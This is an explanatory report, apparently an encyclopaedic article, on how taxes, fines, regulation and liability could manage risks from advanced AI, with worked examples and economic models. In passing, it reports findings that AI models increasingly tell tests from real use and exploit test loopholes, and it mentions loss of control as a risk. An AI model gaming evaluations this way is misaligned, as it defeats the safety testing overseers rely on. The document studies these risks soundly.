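# Taxes, penalties and regulation as instruments for managing risks from advanced AI

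## What taxes, penalties and regulation are, and which AI risks they would address

Governments use taxes, penalties and regulation to limit the harm that companies do to other people. Examples are fuel duties, fines for dumping waste and safety approval for medicines. Governments could apply the same instruments to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Economists usually study these instruments together with liability, which lets victims claim compensation in court.

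*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. The first is malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The second is malfunctions, which range from unreliable answers to systems that escape human control. The third is systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. Some of these harms already occur, while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

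Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (each law sets its own threshold for who counts). There are few of them because training such a model takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing work that goes into training or running AI. Compute is often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in its summary of known models, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 million billion billion operations. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so newer models have probably used more. The hardware is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's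 largest AI data centre in November 2026, and puts Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of its capacity.

### Why a developer may release a harmful system

Suppose that releasing a new model would earn its developer $1 billion and cause an expected harm to other people of $3 billion. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of $300 billion in damage comes to $3 billion. If nobody else gains, the release leaves the world $2 billion worse off. The developer releases the model anyway, because the harm falls on other people. It need not be reckless, and may know both figures exactly. Economists call such a harm an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in it and that its price does not reflect.

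The same gap distorts decisions about how much care to take. Suppose $200 million of extra testing and safeguards would cut the expected harm from $3 billion to $500 million. The developer would bear the whole cost and receive none of the saving, so it has no financial reason to do the work. Yet the safer release would be worthwhile, because $1 billion minus the $200 million cost and the $500 million in expected harm leaves a net gain of $300 million. A well-designed instrument would bring about the safer release, while a poorly designed one might permit the dangerous release or stop both.

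Gabriel Weil, a law professor writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), thinks the main market failure in AI risk is that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. He adds that safety research has features of a public good, a problem that liability alone cannot solve.

In principle, the people at risk could pay the developer to hold back, since any sum between $1 billion and $3 billion would leave both sides better off. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains why such bargains often fail. Victims may be too numerous to organise, may not know in advance who will injure them, or may not know that they are in danger. Most people an AI accident might hurt are in that position.

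### What triggers each instrument, and what the government must know

A tax is a payment due on a lawful activity, whether or not the payer has broken any rule. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm the activity does to others. In the example, it would be $3 billion for the untested release and $500 million for the tested one. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) also considers taxes with other purposes, such as redistributing AI's gains or paying for its regulators.

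A penalty is a payment or other sanction that an authority imposes for breaking a rule, and a fine is a penalty in money. Regulation sets rules for conduct in advance, such as by requiring tests, limiting inputs, or requiring approval before release. Liability is a legal duty to compensate those harmed, which a court decides after the harm. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court's standard demands, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of strict liability, and wants frontier AI treated similarly.

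| Instrument | What triggers it | When it applies | What the government must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | A taxed activity, lawful or not harmful in itself | Usually before any harm | The expected harm, and a quantity on which to charge |
| Penalty | A breach of a rule | After the breach, even if no harm followed | What conduct to forbid, and who broke the rule |
| Regulation | An activity that the rule covers | Before harm | Which precautions work, and whether they are worth their cost |
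| Liability | Harm, and usually a victim who sues | After harm | The actual harm and its cause; for negligence, also the right level of care |

The differences in the last column matter a great deal for AI. Shavell points out that any of these methods could produce the best result if the government knew everything. A corrective tax or strict liability requires the government to know less, because the company weighs the payment against its own costs of precaution. In the example, a tax authority would need the two figures for expected harm, while a regulator would need to know that the $200 million of testing exists, that it works and that it is worth the money. A flat tax of $3 billion on every release, tested or untested, would stop the valuable release as well as the dangerous one.

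Liability requires the least government work in advance. Courts need only measure harm that has occurred, and administrative costs arise only if something goes wrong. LawAI similarly argued in comments of April 2025 that approval regimes and detailed rules depend on policymakers' ability to identify specific precautions early, whereas a court decides later, with more evidence. But liability depends on victims who can trace their injury and sue for it. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) therefore treats the tax as a supplement to liability, to cover harms that would not lead to a suit. Shavell's earlier *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) likewise favours combining liability with regulation, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay.

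### Paying for permission and paying for wrongdoing

In 1984 the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished between prices, which people pay for doing what the law permits, and sanctions, which they suffer for doing what it forbids. A tax is a price and a fine is a sanction, even if both take the same amount of money from a company. According to Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a summary of Cooter's article, a sanction makes a person's costs jump when they cross the legal limit. Most people stay within a reasonable limit, so setting it correctly may matter more than setting the exact penalty. A tax creates no such jump. It suits a government that can estimate the harm from an activity but does not know how much of the activity to allow, while a sanction suits one that knows which conduct is unacceptable but cannot estimate the harm.

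The distinction does not always hold in practice. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. Late arrivals at those six rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force, and did not fall back after it was dropped. There was no comparable change at the four centres without a fine.

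Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. Before it, parents who were often late risked an unspecified and possibly serious response. Afterwards, they had reason to believe that a small payment was the worst that could happen. The study shows that a small fine without stigma can work like a price. It does not show that fines fail in general, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large one would have ended the lateness. A developer that expects $1 billion from a release and faces at most a $50 million fine, with no threat to its licence or reputation, has much the same choice as the parents had.

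### Which instrument suits which risk

Taxes fit best where harm is frequent and somebody already measures it. Faivre and Cen's clearest case is the electricity and water that data centres consume. Utilities meter both, and neighbours bear part of the cost through higher bills and network upgrades. A uniform tax rate would still be imprecise, because using a gallon of water matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. Other everyday harms are much harder to price. Scams, fraud and sexual images made with AI are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on how common and how serious they are. Faivre and Cen object in principle to taxing privacy loss and discrimination, because a tax would imply that a certain amount of violation is acceptable if the company pays. Prohibitions with penalties avoid that implication.

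A company may be unable to pay for the damage from a rare, large accident. If an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, disabled a national payment network, the damage might exceed everything its developer owned. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages or fine, and the threat of a lawsuit then deters it too little. Shavell gives the example of a firm with assets of $100,000 whose activity has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The firm could pay only a tenth of the damage after an accident, but it could easily pay a tax beforehand equal to the expected harm of $10,000.

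That solution requires someone to know the 1% probability. For catastrophic AI risks, Faivre and Cen call both the probability and the expected harm inherently speculative. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that corrective taxes fall short of the best outcome when people hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use any trial results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the system. The risk of rare accidents can therefore justify advance payment as well as advance testing, depending on how well anyone can estimate the odds.

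When customers misuse a model, the person who does the harm may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A token tax, which charges for each unit of text or other output that an AI service sells, would charge a student and a fraudster the same rate, so it might reduce total use without singling out the dangerous part. Rules that require safeguards, and penalties for leaving them out, are better targeted. Liability can help if it falls on someone with control over the wrongdoer, as it does when an employer answers for an employee. A developer that can screen requests and close accounts has some of that control. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A developer largely loses this control if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Nobody can then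 recall the copies, so any instrument has to apply before publication.

Payments such as taxes and compensation are least useful against an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. A tax might make dangerous development rarer but could not repair the damage, and compensation requires a working court and living claimants. This is the main argument for rules that apply before harm occurs. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) argues that intervening only after harm defeats the purpose when the harm is extinction, and that companies should have to show that a system is safe before they develop it. Miotti also proposes a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP on training, with an exception for one international project. Grok 4's training compute is estimated at about 500 times that cap.

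Safety is hard to prove. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous system could pass. A compute cap does not rely on such tests, but compute is only a proxy for danger. A fixed threshold also covers more systems as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

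### The two main objections

Critics object that these measures slow beneficial development. AI already has uses in medicine, science and education, and developers keep only part of the value they create. The rest is a positive externality, so a government that charges developers for harm to others but doesn't reward them for benefits to others will end up with too little AI. Delay also means that some patients die before a treatment arrives, and lost productivity growth compounds. These losses are close to certain, whereas the gravest risks are disputed and may never materialise. The burden may also fall hardest on small companies. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's argument that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. If investment moves abroad, the cautious country loses the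 economic gains and its influence over safety, while the technology is still developed somewhere less careful.

The other objection is that governments cannot enforce such measures. "AI" has no stable definition, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies can relabel a system or adjust its design to fall just outside the one a rule uses. Companies can also split into several firms to stay below a threshold, or move computing, intellectual property or reported profits to another country. Such moves abroad are a form of leakage, in which an activity shifts to places or forms that the rule does not reach. Nobody can measure the most important harms, so any tax rate would be a guess. Regulators know less than the companies they oversee and struggle to hire equally knowledgeable staff, and the companies have the money to lobby for exemptions. On this view, the rules would mainly bind developers that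 were already careful and give an advantage to those that hide what they do.

### What the evidence can settle

Most of the evidence on these instruments is indirect, because no government can let AI catastrophes happen in order to compare outcomes with and without them. Economic theory can show which instrument works best under stated assumptions, such as that a regulator knows the expected harm, but not whether those assumptions hold for AI. Mathematical models of competing developers can show how a tax or a limit on development speed might change a race, and when it might backfire, but researchers choose the values for risk and reward in these models.

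Trials and natural experiments offer firmer evidence of cause and effect, because they compare people or firms that faced a fine, tax or inspection with similar ones that did not. But the situations they study, such as fines for parents in Haifa who collected their children late from day care, are very different from a company's decision whether to release a $1 billion product. Long experience with medicines, nuclear plants and personal data shows what large regulatory systems cost and whether they last, but this experience rarely shows what would have happened without them. Accidents in those industries also differ from AI failures in scale and in how quickly engineers can diagnose them.

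AI laws set out duties and maximum penalties, and enforcement records show whether authorities use them. Neither proves that a developer behaved more safely as a result. Tax proposals show what legislators consider workable, and their revenue estimates are forecasts. Once a tax is enacted, it may be possible to measure how much money it raised and how much activity moved elsewhere. However, a fall in the taxed activity is evidence of lower risk only if that activity was a good measure of the danger.

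## Economic theory of taxing catastrophic risk

A corrective tax makes a company's most profitable choice also the best choice for society. Suppose a company chooses an amount x of some activity, which earns it B(x) and does harm H(x) to other people. The best amount for society is where the gain from one more unit, B′(x), equals the extra harm from that unit, H′(x), which economists call the marginal external harm. An untaxed company ignores the harm and expands the activity until B′(x) falls to zero. A company that pays a tax t on each unit stops where B′(x) = t. The government should therefore set t equal to the marginal external harm at the best amount for society.

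Releasing an AI model is a yes-or-no decision, which simplifies the formula. If a release adds a probability q of a disaster that would cost other people an amount D, the right tax is q × D. For a $10 trillion disaster, the tax is $1 billion if the release adds a one in ten thousand chance (q = 0.0001) and $100 billion if it adds a one in a hundred chance (q = 0.01). A developer that expects to earn $20 billion from the release would go ahead under the smaller tax but not the larger one, so whether it releases the same model depends on the estimate of q.

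In 1971 the economists Baumol and Oates observed, in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, that taxes equal to marginal damage had rarely proved feasible. They proposed choosing a standard of environmental quality first, then setting charges high enough to meet it. This works for river pollution because officials can keep measuring the water and raise the charge if it is still dirty, but they have no comparable way to measure the probability of an AI catastrophe.

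### What experts believe about the risk

Existential risk from AI is roughly the risk that it causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The best-known estimates come from surveys of AI researchers. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 people with publications in leading AI outlets, which Grace and colleagues reported in 2024. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The mean was above 10% because a minority gave much higher figures. A 2022 survey had a median of about 10%.

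Leading AI researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Guerreiro and colleagues point to three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. Major insurers, whose business is to price risks, have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

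Even a perfect survey would not supply the q in the formula, because researchers estimate the total risk from AI, whereas the tax depends on how much risk a single release adds. People who agree on the total could therefore still disagree widely about the tax. Suppose they agree on a 5% chance of a disaster that would cause $10 trillion in damage. If 500 releases contributed equally to that risk, each would add 0.01 percentage points, and the tax on each would be $1 billion. If only five releases contributed, each would add one percentage point, and the tax on each would be $100 billion.

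### What a life-saving budget implies for a tax

The size of the harm is also disputable, and $10 trillion is small compared with the harm from extinction. Jones starts from the roughly $10 million per life that US agencies use when deciding on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spreading that amount over the period gives 5–10% of income a year.

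How much to spend also depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's basic formula, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the effectiveness of spending times the risk times the value of a life relative to a year's consumption. With cautious figures, this gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that raising safety spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level.

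Since these numbers are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with the other main values. In 65.1% of them, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, which for the United States is nearly $300 billion. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the simulations it was zero, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These results count only people alive today. They depend heavily on the ranges Jones chose, above all for the effectiveness of spending, on which there is hardly any evidence.

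A budget for safety research differs from a corrective tax. If no amount of research could make a dangerous model safer, Jones's formula would set the research budget at zero, but the right tax on releasing that model would still be q × D, because holding it back would avoid the harm. The tax also doesn't need to fund the budget, and it would raise no money if it stopped every dangerous release. Jones takes AI development as given and only asks, in closing, whether governments should fund safety research by taxing the chips that AI runs on.

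The value of the harm does carry over to a tax. A release that added one chance in 100,000 to every American's risk of death would impose a cost of $100 per person, or about $34 billion for 340 million people. That is far more than the $1 billion in the first example, although the added probability is ten times smaller.

### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

Guerreiro and colleagues model the developer's beliefs as well as the regulator's ignorance. Their model has two periods, one developer and many identical households. In period one, the developer decides how many people may use its system. The harm to others grows with the number of users, but so does the chance of learning how harmful the system is, so a limited release works as a test. In period two, everybody sees the result, and the developer either releases the system widely or withdraws it.

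Without intervention, the developer takes too much risk for two reasons. It counts at most its own share of the harm, as if it were one household among all those affected. It also expects the harm to be less severe than society does, by an amount the regulator cannot observe.

A developer pays a tax on realised harm once the damage is known. If the developer and society hold the same beliefs about the risk, this tax gives the developer the right incentive, because it expects to pay exactly what society expects to lose. But suppose society puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at one in a hundred and the developer puts it at one in ten thousand. Society expects to lose $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion in tax, so it releases a product that will earn it $20 billion. The incentive is a hundred times too weak, even though the tax equals the full damage and even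 if the developer could pay it. A developer that could not pay in full would have even less reason to take care.

A tax on expected harm avoids much of this. The regulator charges $100 billion in advance, based on its own estimate of the expected harm, so the developer's opinion of the danger no longer affects the bill. At the final release decision, such a tax can achieve the best outcome if the regulator charges nothing for a system that tests well and takes all the revenue from one that tests badly, so that every developer withdraws a system that tests badly.

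An optimistic developer expects good results from the test and a profitable launch afterwards, so it values testing more than society does and gives too many people access too early. To correct this, the period-one tax would have to include the difference between what the developer and society each expect to gain from the test. The regulator can't see that difference, and developers will pretend to be pessimists to pay less if it asks them, so the regulator has to set a single rate for everyone. The most optimistic developers will then tend to run tests that are too large, and the most cautious ones will tend to run tests that are too small.

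Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage rule, a limited trial followed by approval or withdrawal, replaces the tax with a cap on the number of users. Unless the regulator is fairly sure that the harm is small, it sets the cap for the first period at the test size that is best for society. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so will test on as many users as the cap allows. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as evidence that developers sometimes test this way without being required to. In their model, though, an unregulated developer that tests will do so on too many users.

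"Best for society" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that is wrongly alarmed would use the same rule to hold back a harmless product. The regulator also still has to estimate the benefits, the harm and how much a test of a given size reveals. The case against taxes applies only to simple charges per user. A tax that confiscated the developer's revenue whenever it departed from the permitted number of users would work as well as the cap, but it would in effect be a prohibition. Guerreiro and colleagues think taxes or damages on realised harm work well where developers know far more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the danger, and courts can enforce payment.

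*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) is more favourable to taxes. In its model, scientists can work on two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. If each provider pays a tax in advance equal to the expected harm, users adopt the right technology and, under a technical assumption about research, scientists also divide their efforts correctly. This result differs from the previous one because everybody starts with the same estimate of the risk, so expected harm is a single number that nobody has a motive to misreport. Gans's tax also begins in the second period, after the first round of use has produced evidence, so it does not have to control the size of a test. The previous result's assumption that beliefs are hidden and differ seems closer to the facts about AI, given how far experts disagree. Neither paper measures how much welfare a reasonably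 good tax would lose.

Gans then adds the practical limits that the government may act only against a technology it knows to be harmful, and that companies cannot pay more than the value they have created. Under these limits, liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst. A drawback of a tax here is that it can push users from a technology with known harms to a rival whose harms nobody has yet discovered. This ranking holds only for moderate harm, no more than twice the benefit of a single technical advance. Gans accepts that much larger harm strengthens the case for bans, and a catastrophe would cause harm on that scale.

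### Prices or quantities

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives a reason to prefer a limit to a tax in some cases. It compares setting a price with ordering an amount. If the regulator knows all costs and benefits, the two are equivalent, because for every price there is an amount that companies would choose in response. They differ when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost.

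Suppose a regulator wants a developer to test a model before release. Each unit of testing costs $1 million more than the one before. If testing turns out to be cheap, the 50th unit costs $50 million; if expensive, it costs $90 million. The two cases are equally likely. The regulator can order exactly 50 units, or charge the developer $70 million for every unit missing from a full programme of 100. Under the charge, the developer will carry out 70 units if testing is cheap and 30 if it is expensive.

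Which policy is better depends on how much harm each additional unit of testing prevents. If every unit prevents $70 million of expected harm, the charge is ideal because the developer does more testing when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. Suppose instead that the 50th unit prevents $70 million, but each unit prevents $3 million less than the one before. Stopping at 30 units then leaves serious dangers in place, and going on to 70 wastes money. The table gives the average loss compared with a regulator that knew the costs in advance.

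| Harm prevented by each unit of testing | Loss from ordering 50 units | Loss from charging $70 million per missing unit |
|---|---|---|
| Always $70 million | $200 million | None |
| Falls by $3 million with each unit | $50 million | $450 million |

*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) restates the general rule that setting a price is better when the marginal benefit changes less steeply than the marginal cost, and setting a quantity is better in the opposite case. Weitzman's 1974 article gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come, so ordering the planes is safer.

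For AI, this favours taxes on harms that accumulate evenly, such as those from each extra gallon of cooling water, and favours limits where danger rises sharply beyond some level of capability. That does not make a dispute over q a reason to prefer a cap, because, as Weitzman insists, finding the right quantity takes exactly the same information as finding the right price. A regulator that is badly wrong about the danger will set the wrong cap as well as the wrong tax.

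### The first company past a dangerous level

Fuel taxes work partly because a thousand cars do about a thousand times the harm of one. Risk from AI may not grow in proportion like this, because the first company to build a model with some dangerous capability could add most of the risk, while companies that later match it add little. A charge per unit of computing or per model would then not reflect how much risk each company adds.

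Suppose the pioneer adds 0.001 to the probability of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 billion, and nine followers each add 0.00001, or $100 million. Raising the total of $10.9 billion through a uniform charge would cost each company $1.09 billion. The pioneer would pay about a ninth of the expected harm it caused, and the followers about eleven times theirs. The charge would do little to discourage the dangerous step and would heavily burden the safer ones. Another weakness of a token tax is that it collects nothing until customers start to use the model, after the pioneer has already built and released it.

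This is a strong objection to a flat rate, but not to the formula q × D, as long as q can differ from one release to the next. A government could, for example, base the charge on how far a new model surpasses the most capable existing one. It would then have to measure capability, guess how quickly danger grows with it, and allow for the possibility that a pioneer makes its rivals hurry, which raises the pioneer's true q. The pioneer's charge might be so large that it amounted to refusing permission for the release. Weitzman's equivalence between prices and quantities also assumes smooth curves of a regular shape, and without them there may be no price that produces the amount the regulator wants. Because so few companies are near the frontier, deciding on each release separately is at least practicable, as it never could be for motorists.

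### Learning by waiting and learning by using

A government that doesn't know the risk can also wait until it knows more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) work out how long it should wait. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. The danger, if there is one, becomes known over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, so each year in which none appears makes society more confident that the technology is safe.

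The numerical example starts with a 20% probability of disaster, double the median in the 2022 survey, because it also covers harms short of extinction. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best course in this example is to spread adoption over about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay sacrifices relatively little when the gains keep growing for a long time. These adoption times deserve little weight, since they follow from assumptions such as damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance that a sector cannot go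 back to the old technology.

A tax on use could bring about this slow adoption. For each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula amounts to

tax = probability that a disaster strikes now × probability that the sector cannot switch back × future damage to others.

The rate would rise as the technology became more capable and fall as confidence in it grew. It would also have to differ between sectors. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great damage to democracy, and under a uniform tax it could be among the first to adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest closing the most dangerous sectors to the technology until the risk is low enough, and find that combining this with a tax generally works better than either measure alone.

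Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gets very different advice. Here people discover harm only by using the technology. If half of all potential users adopt a harmful system, there is a 50% chance that the harm shows up in that period. Let the benefit of full adoption be b, the damage d, and the probability of damage μ. A government that could learn nothing would allow adoption only if μ was below b/d. If it can learn from use and reverse its decision afterwards, it should allow adoption up to

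μ = (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the weight it gives to the second period. With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and δ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 25% to about 39%. Between those figures the government expects to lose in the first period, but what it learns is worth the price.

If adoption can't be reversed, a government otherwise inclined to allow the technology should hold back somewhat, while a moderately pessimistic one may still want a little early use for the information it provides. If laboratories can discover the harm without any public use, there is no reason to hurry.

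The dispute between these economists is largely about where the evidence of harm will come from. Some effects, such as what happens to schools when every pupil has a chatbot, will appear only in wide use, and Gans has the better case on these. Gans writes mainly about harms of this kind, including job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and explicitly separates them from fears about much more powerful systems. Experts can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with biological weapons, but Bengio and colleagues reported that recent models tend to distinguish tests from real use, which makes such tests less informative. Learning through use also works only if people survive the first accident. In Gans's model, the government allows one bad period and then switches the technology off, but after extinction there would be no later period in which to do so.

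The objection that regulation slows beneficial development is therefore strong when the potential harms are ordinary and reversible, since delay means losing both the benefits and the knowledge that development would bring. It is much weaker when the harms are irreversible.

### Sandboxes and limits that adapt

One compromise is to use AI on a small scale under supervision. In his Project Syndicate article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends such experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage.

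Regulators call such an arrangement a sandbox. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) traces the idea to the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority, which opened the first one in 2016. Financial companies could test new products under supervision, with temporary relief from some rules. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain soon followed, and Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 financial regulators that have adopted the approach. The United States and Germany run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles, and the European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes.

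Financial sandboxes differ from the schemes in the economic models because banks choose to enter them, to get relief from rules. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator imposes the limited test on a developer that would rather sell to more people, and can order the product off the market afterwards. The popularity of financial sandboxes is therefore weak evidence that a compulsory version would work for AI.

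Regulators also need a rule for when to widen a sandbox. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator that is learning about a technology but does not know what else the companies have learned. The policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the companies know, is a quota that changes only when the regulator's own belief about the risk changes. A regulator might allow 10,000 users at first and a million once its own evidence is reassuring, but it would not raise the limit merely because the developer had grown more confident. This rule suits cases where the simple tax fails because companies hold private views about the danger and gain by misreporting them. However, the regulator must be able to gather and judge its own evidence.

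### Taxing a harm that nobody could repair

A tax on realised harm gives developers no incentive to avoid the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to collect it.

A tax paid in advance avoids that objection because it works by changing the developer's decision, which it can do even if the government never has enough money to compensate anyone. But the tax has to be due before the dangerous step. If the danger is that an AI system escapes human control during development, the tax must be due before training, and a charge on sales would come too late.

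Mistakes in the tax rate are also harder to correct when a release is irreversible. Suppose a regulator believes that q is 0.01 and charges $100 billion, and a developer that expects to earn $150 billion pays and goes ahead. If the true probability was 0.05, the expected harm was $500 billion. The government could raise the tax or stop sales at the first warning signs if it were able to withdraw the product, but it has only one chance to set the rate for an irreversible release.

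In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, irreversibility reduces the two-stage rule to a single decision. The regulator allows the release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise forbids it. A limited public release has no value as a test, because nobody could act on the result. An advance tax based on the same estimate of harm would lead to much the same decisions, but the developer, rather than the regulator, would estimate the benefits, based on its expected profits. That is normally an advantage of taxes, since companies know their own business best, but the advantage is smaller if a developer that underestimates the danger of its system also overestimates what the system will earn.

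## Economic theory of penalties, liability and insurance

A ban on releasing a dangerous model has little effect if breaking it pays. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a gamble and worked out when the gamble stops being worthwhile. Suppose a company gains G from a violation and has a chance p of paying a fine F. On average it keeps G − pF, so a company that cares only about money will obey the rule when

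pF > G, or equivalently F > G/p.

If skipping a required safety test is worth $500 million to a company and the authority punishes one violator in five, the fine must exceed $2.5 billion to deter the violation. If the authority punishes one in twenty, the fine must exceed $10 billion. Delay raises the required fine further. For a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, a fine five years away is equivalent to 62% of its face value today, so the $2.5 billion minimum rises to about $4 billion.

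This condition suits conduct that a government always wants to prevent. If some violations might do more good than harm, the fine should instead equal the harm divided by p. If the expected harm is $3 billion and the chance of punishment is 20%, the fine should be $15 billion. The violator then pays $3 billion on average, as it would under a corrective tax.

Under Becker's condition, a 1% chance of a $50 billion fine deters as well as a 20% chance of a $2.5 billion fine and needs far fewer inspectors, but only if the company has $50 billion to lose. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) separates two problems that earlier writers had treated as one: injurers who escape detection and injurers who cannot pay. A higher fine can make up for weak detection, but raising it beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence.

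### How the form of a fine changes the sum

Once a company has broken a rule, a single fixed fine gives it little reason to stop, whereas a daily fine adds to the penalty for each day it continues. Suppose the $500 million gain arrives at $2 million a day over 250 days. If the chance of punishment is one in five, a fine of more than $10 million per day makes the expected fine for each day larger than that day's gain, and a company that stops on day 50 avoids fines for the remaining 200 days. But if the fines run only from the authority's first warning, the company can stop when the warning arrives and keep everything it has earned.

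Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, set maximum fines as a share of worldwide revenue. A 5% fine would be $2.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue and $50 million for one with $1 billion. But a company's revenue may have little to do with what it gained from a violation or how much danger it caused. A start-up that has spent billions of its investors' money on a powerful model and sold almost nothing would face a very small fine.

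The person who decides to break the rule may also have different interests from the company. For example, suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the shares and expects $20 million from an early launch. A $2.5 billion fine would cost that executive about $2.5 million, or $500,000 on average if the chance of being fined were one in five. A personal fine would have to exceed $100 million to change the decision, and the company could reimburse it unless the law forbade that. The company could not do the same for a prison sentence or a ban from the industry. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a narrower form of personal liability. After certain catastrophes, officers and directors would have to pay compensation themselves if their company had not employed independent experts to investigate risks of that kind.

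A flat maximum fine also gives a company that breaks a rule no reason to limit the violation. Suppose the maximum is $2 billion and the chance of punishment is 20%, so the expected fine is $400 million. If skipping one test gains the company $500 million, it comes out $100 million ahead. If skipping all of them gains it $800 million, it comes out $400 million ahead, because the fine is the same. To give it a reason to stop at one test, the fine for skipping all of them would have to be more than $1.5 billion higher.

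### Companies that cannot pay

Bankruptcy works like a flat maximum fine, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost other people billions, but the company counts only the $100 million it could lose. It may therefore build a plant it should not build, and spend too little on making it safe.

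With AI the gap could be much wider. A developer worth $100 billion that might cause $10 trillion of harm could pay only 1% of the damages, so it gives the harm only 1% of its proper weight. Let x be the amount spent on care, r(x) the resulting chance of disaster, H the harm and A the developer's assets. The best outcome for society minimises x + r(x)H, but a developer liable for everything it causes minimises x + r(x)A. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, the expected harm to other people is $10 billion and the developer's expected loss is $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the developer's expected loss by only $50 million, so the developer would not buy it. In Shavell's model, a company with few enough assets takes no care at all.

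Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes proper care under a negligence rule owes nothing. To show how far this holds, Ramakrishnan adds up the costs for a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to others | Cost plus the developer's expected loss if liable |
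|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
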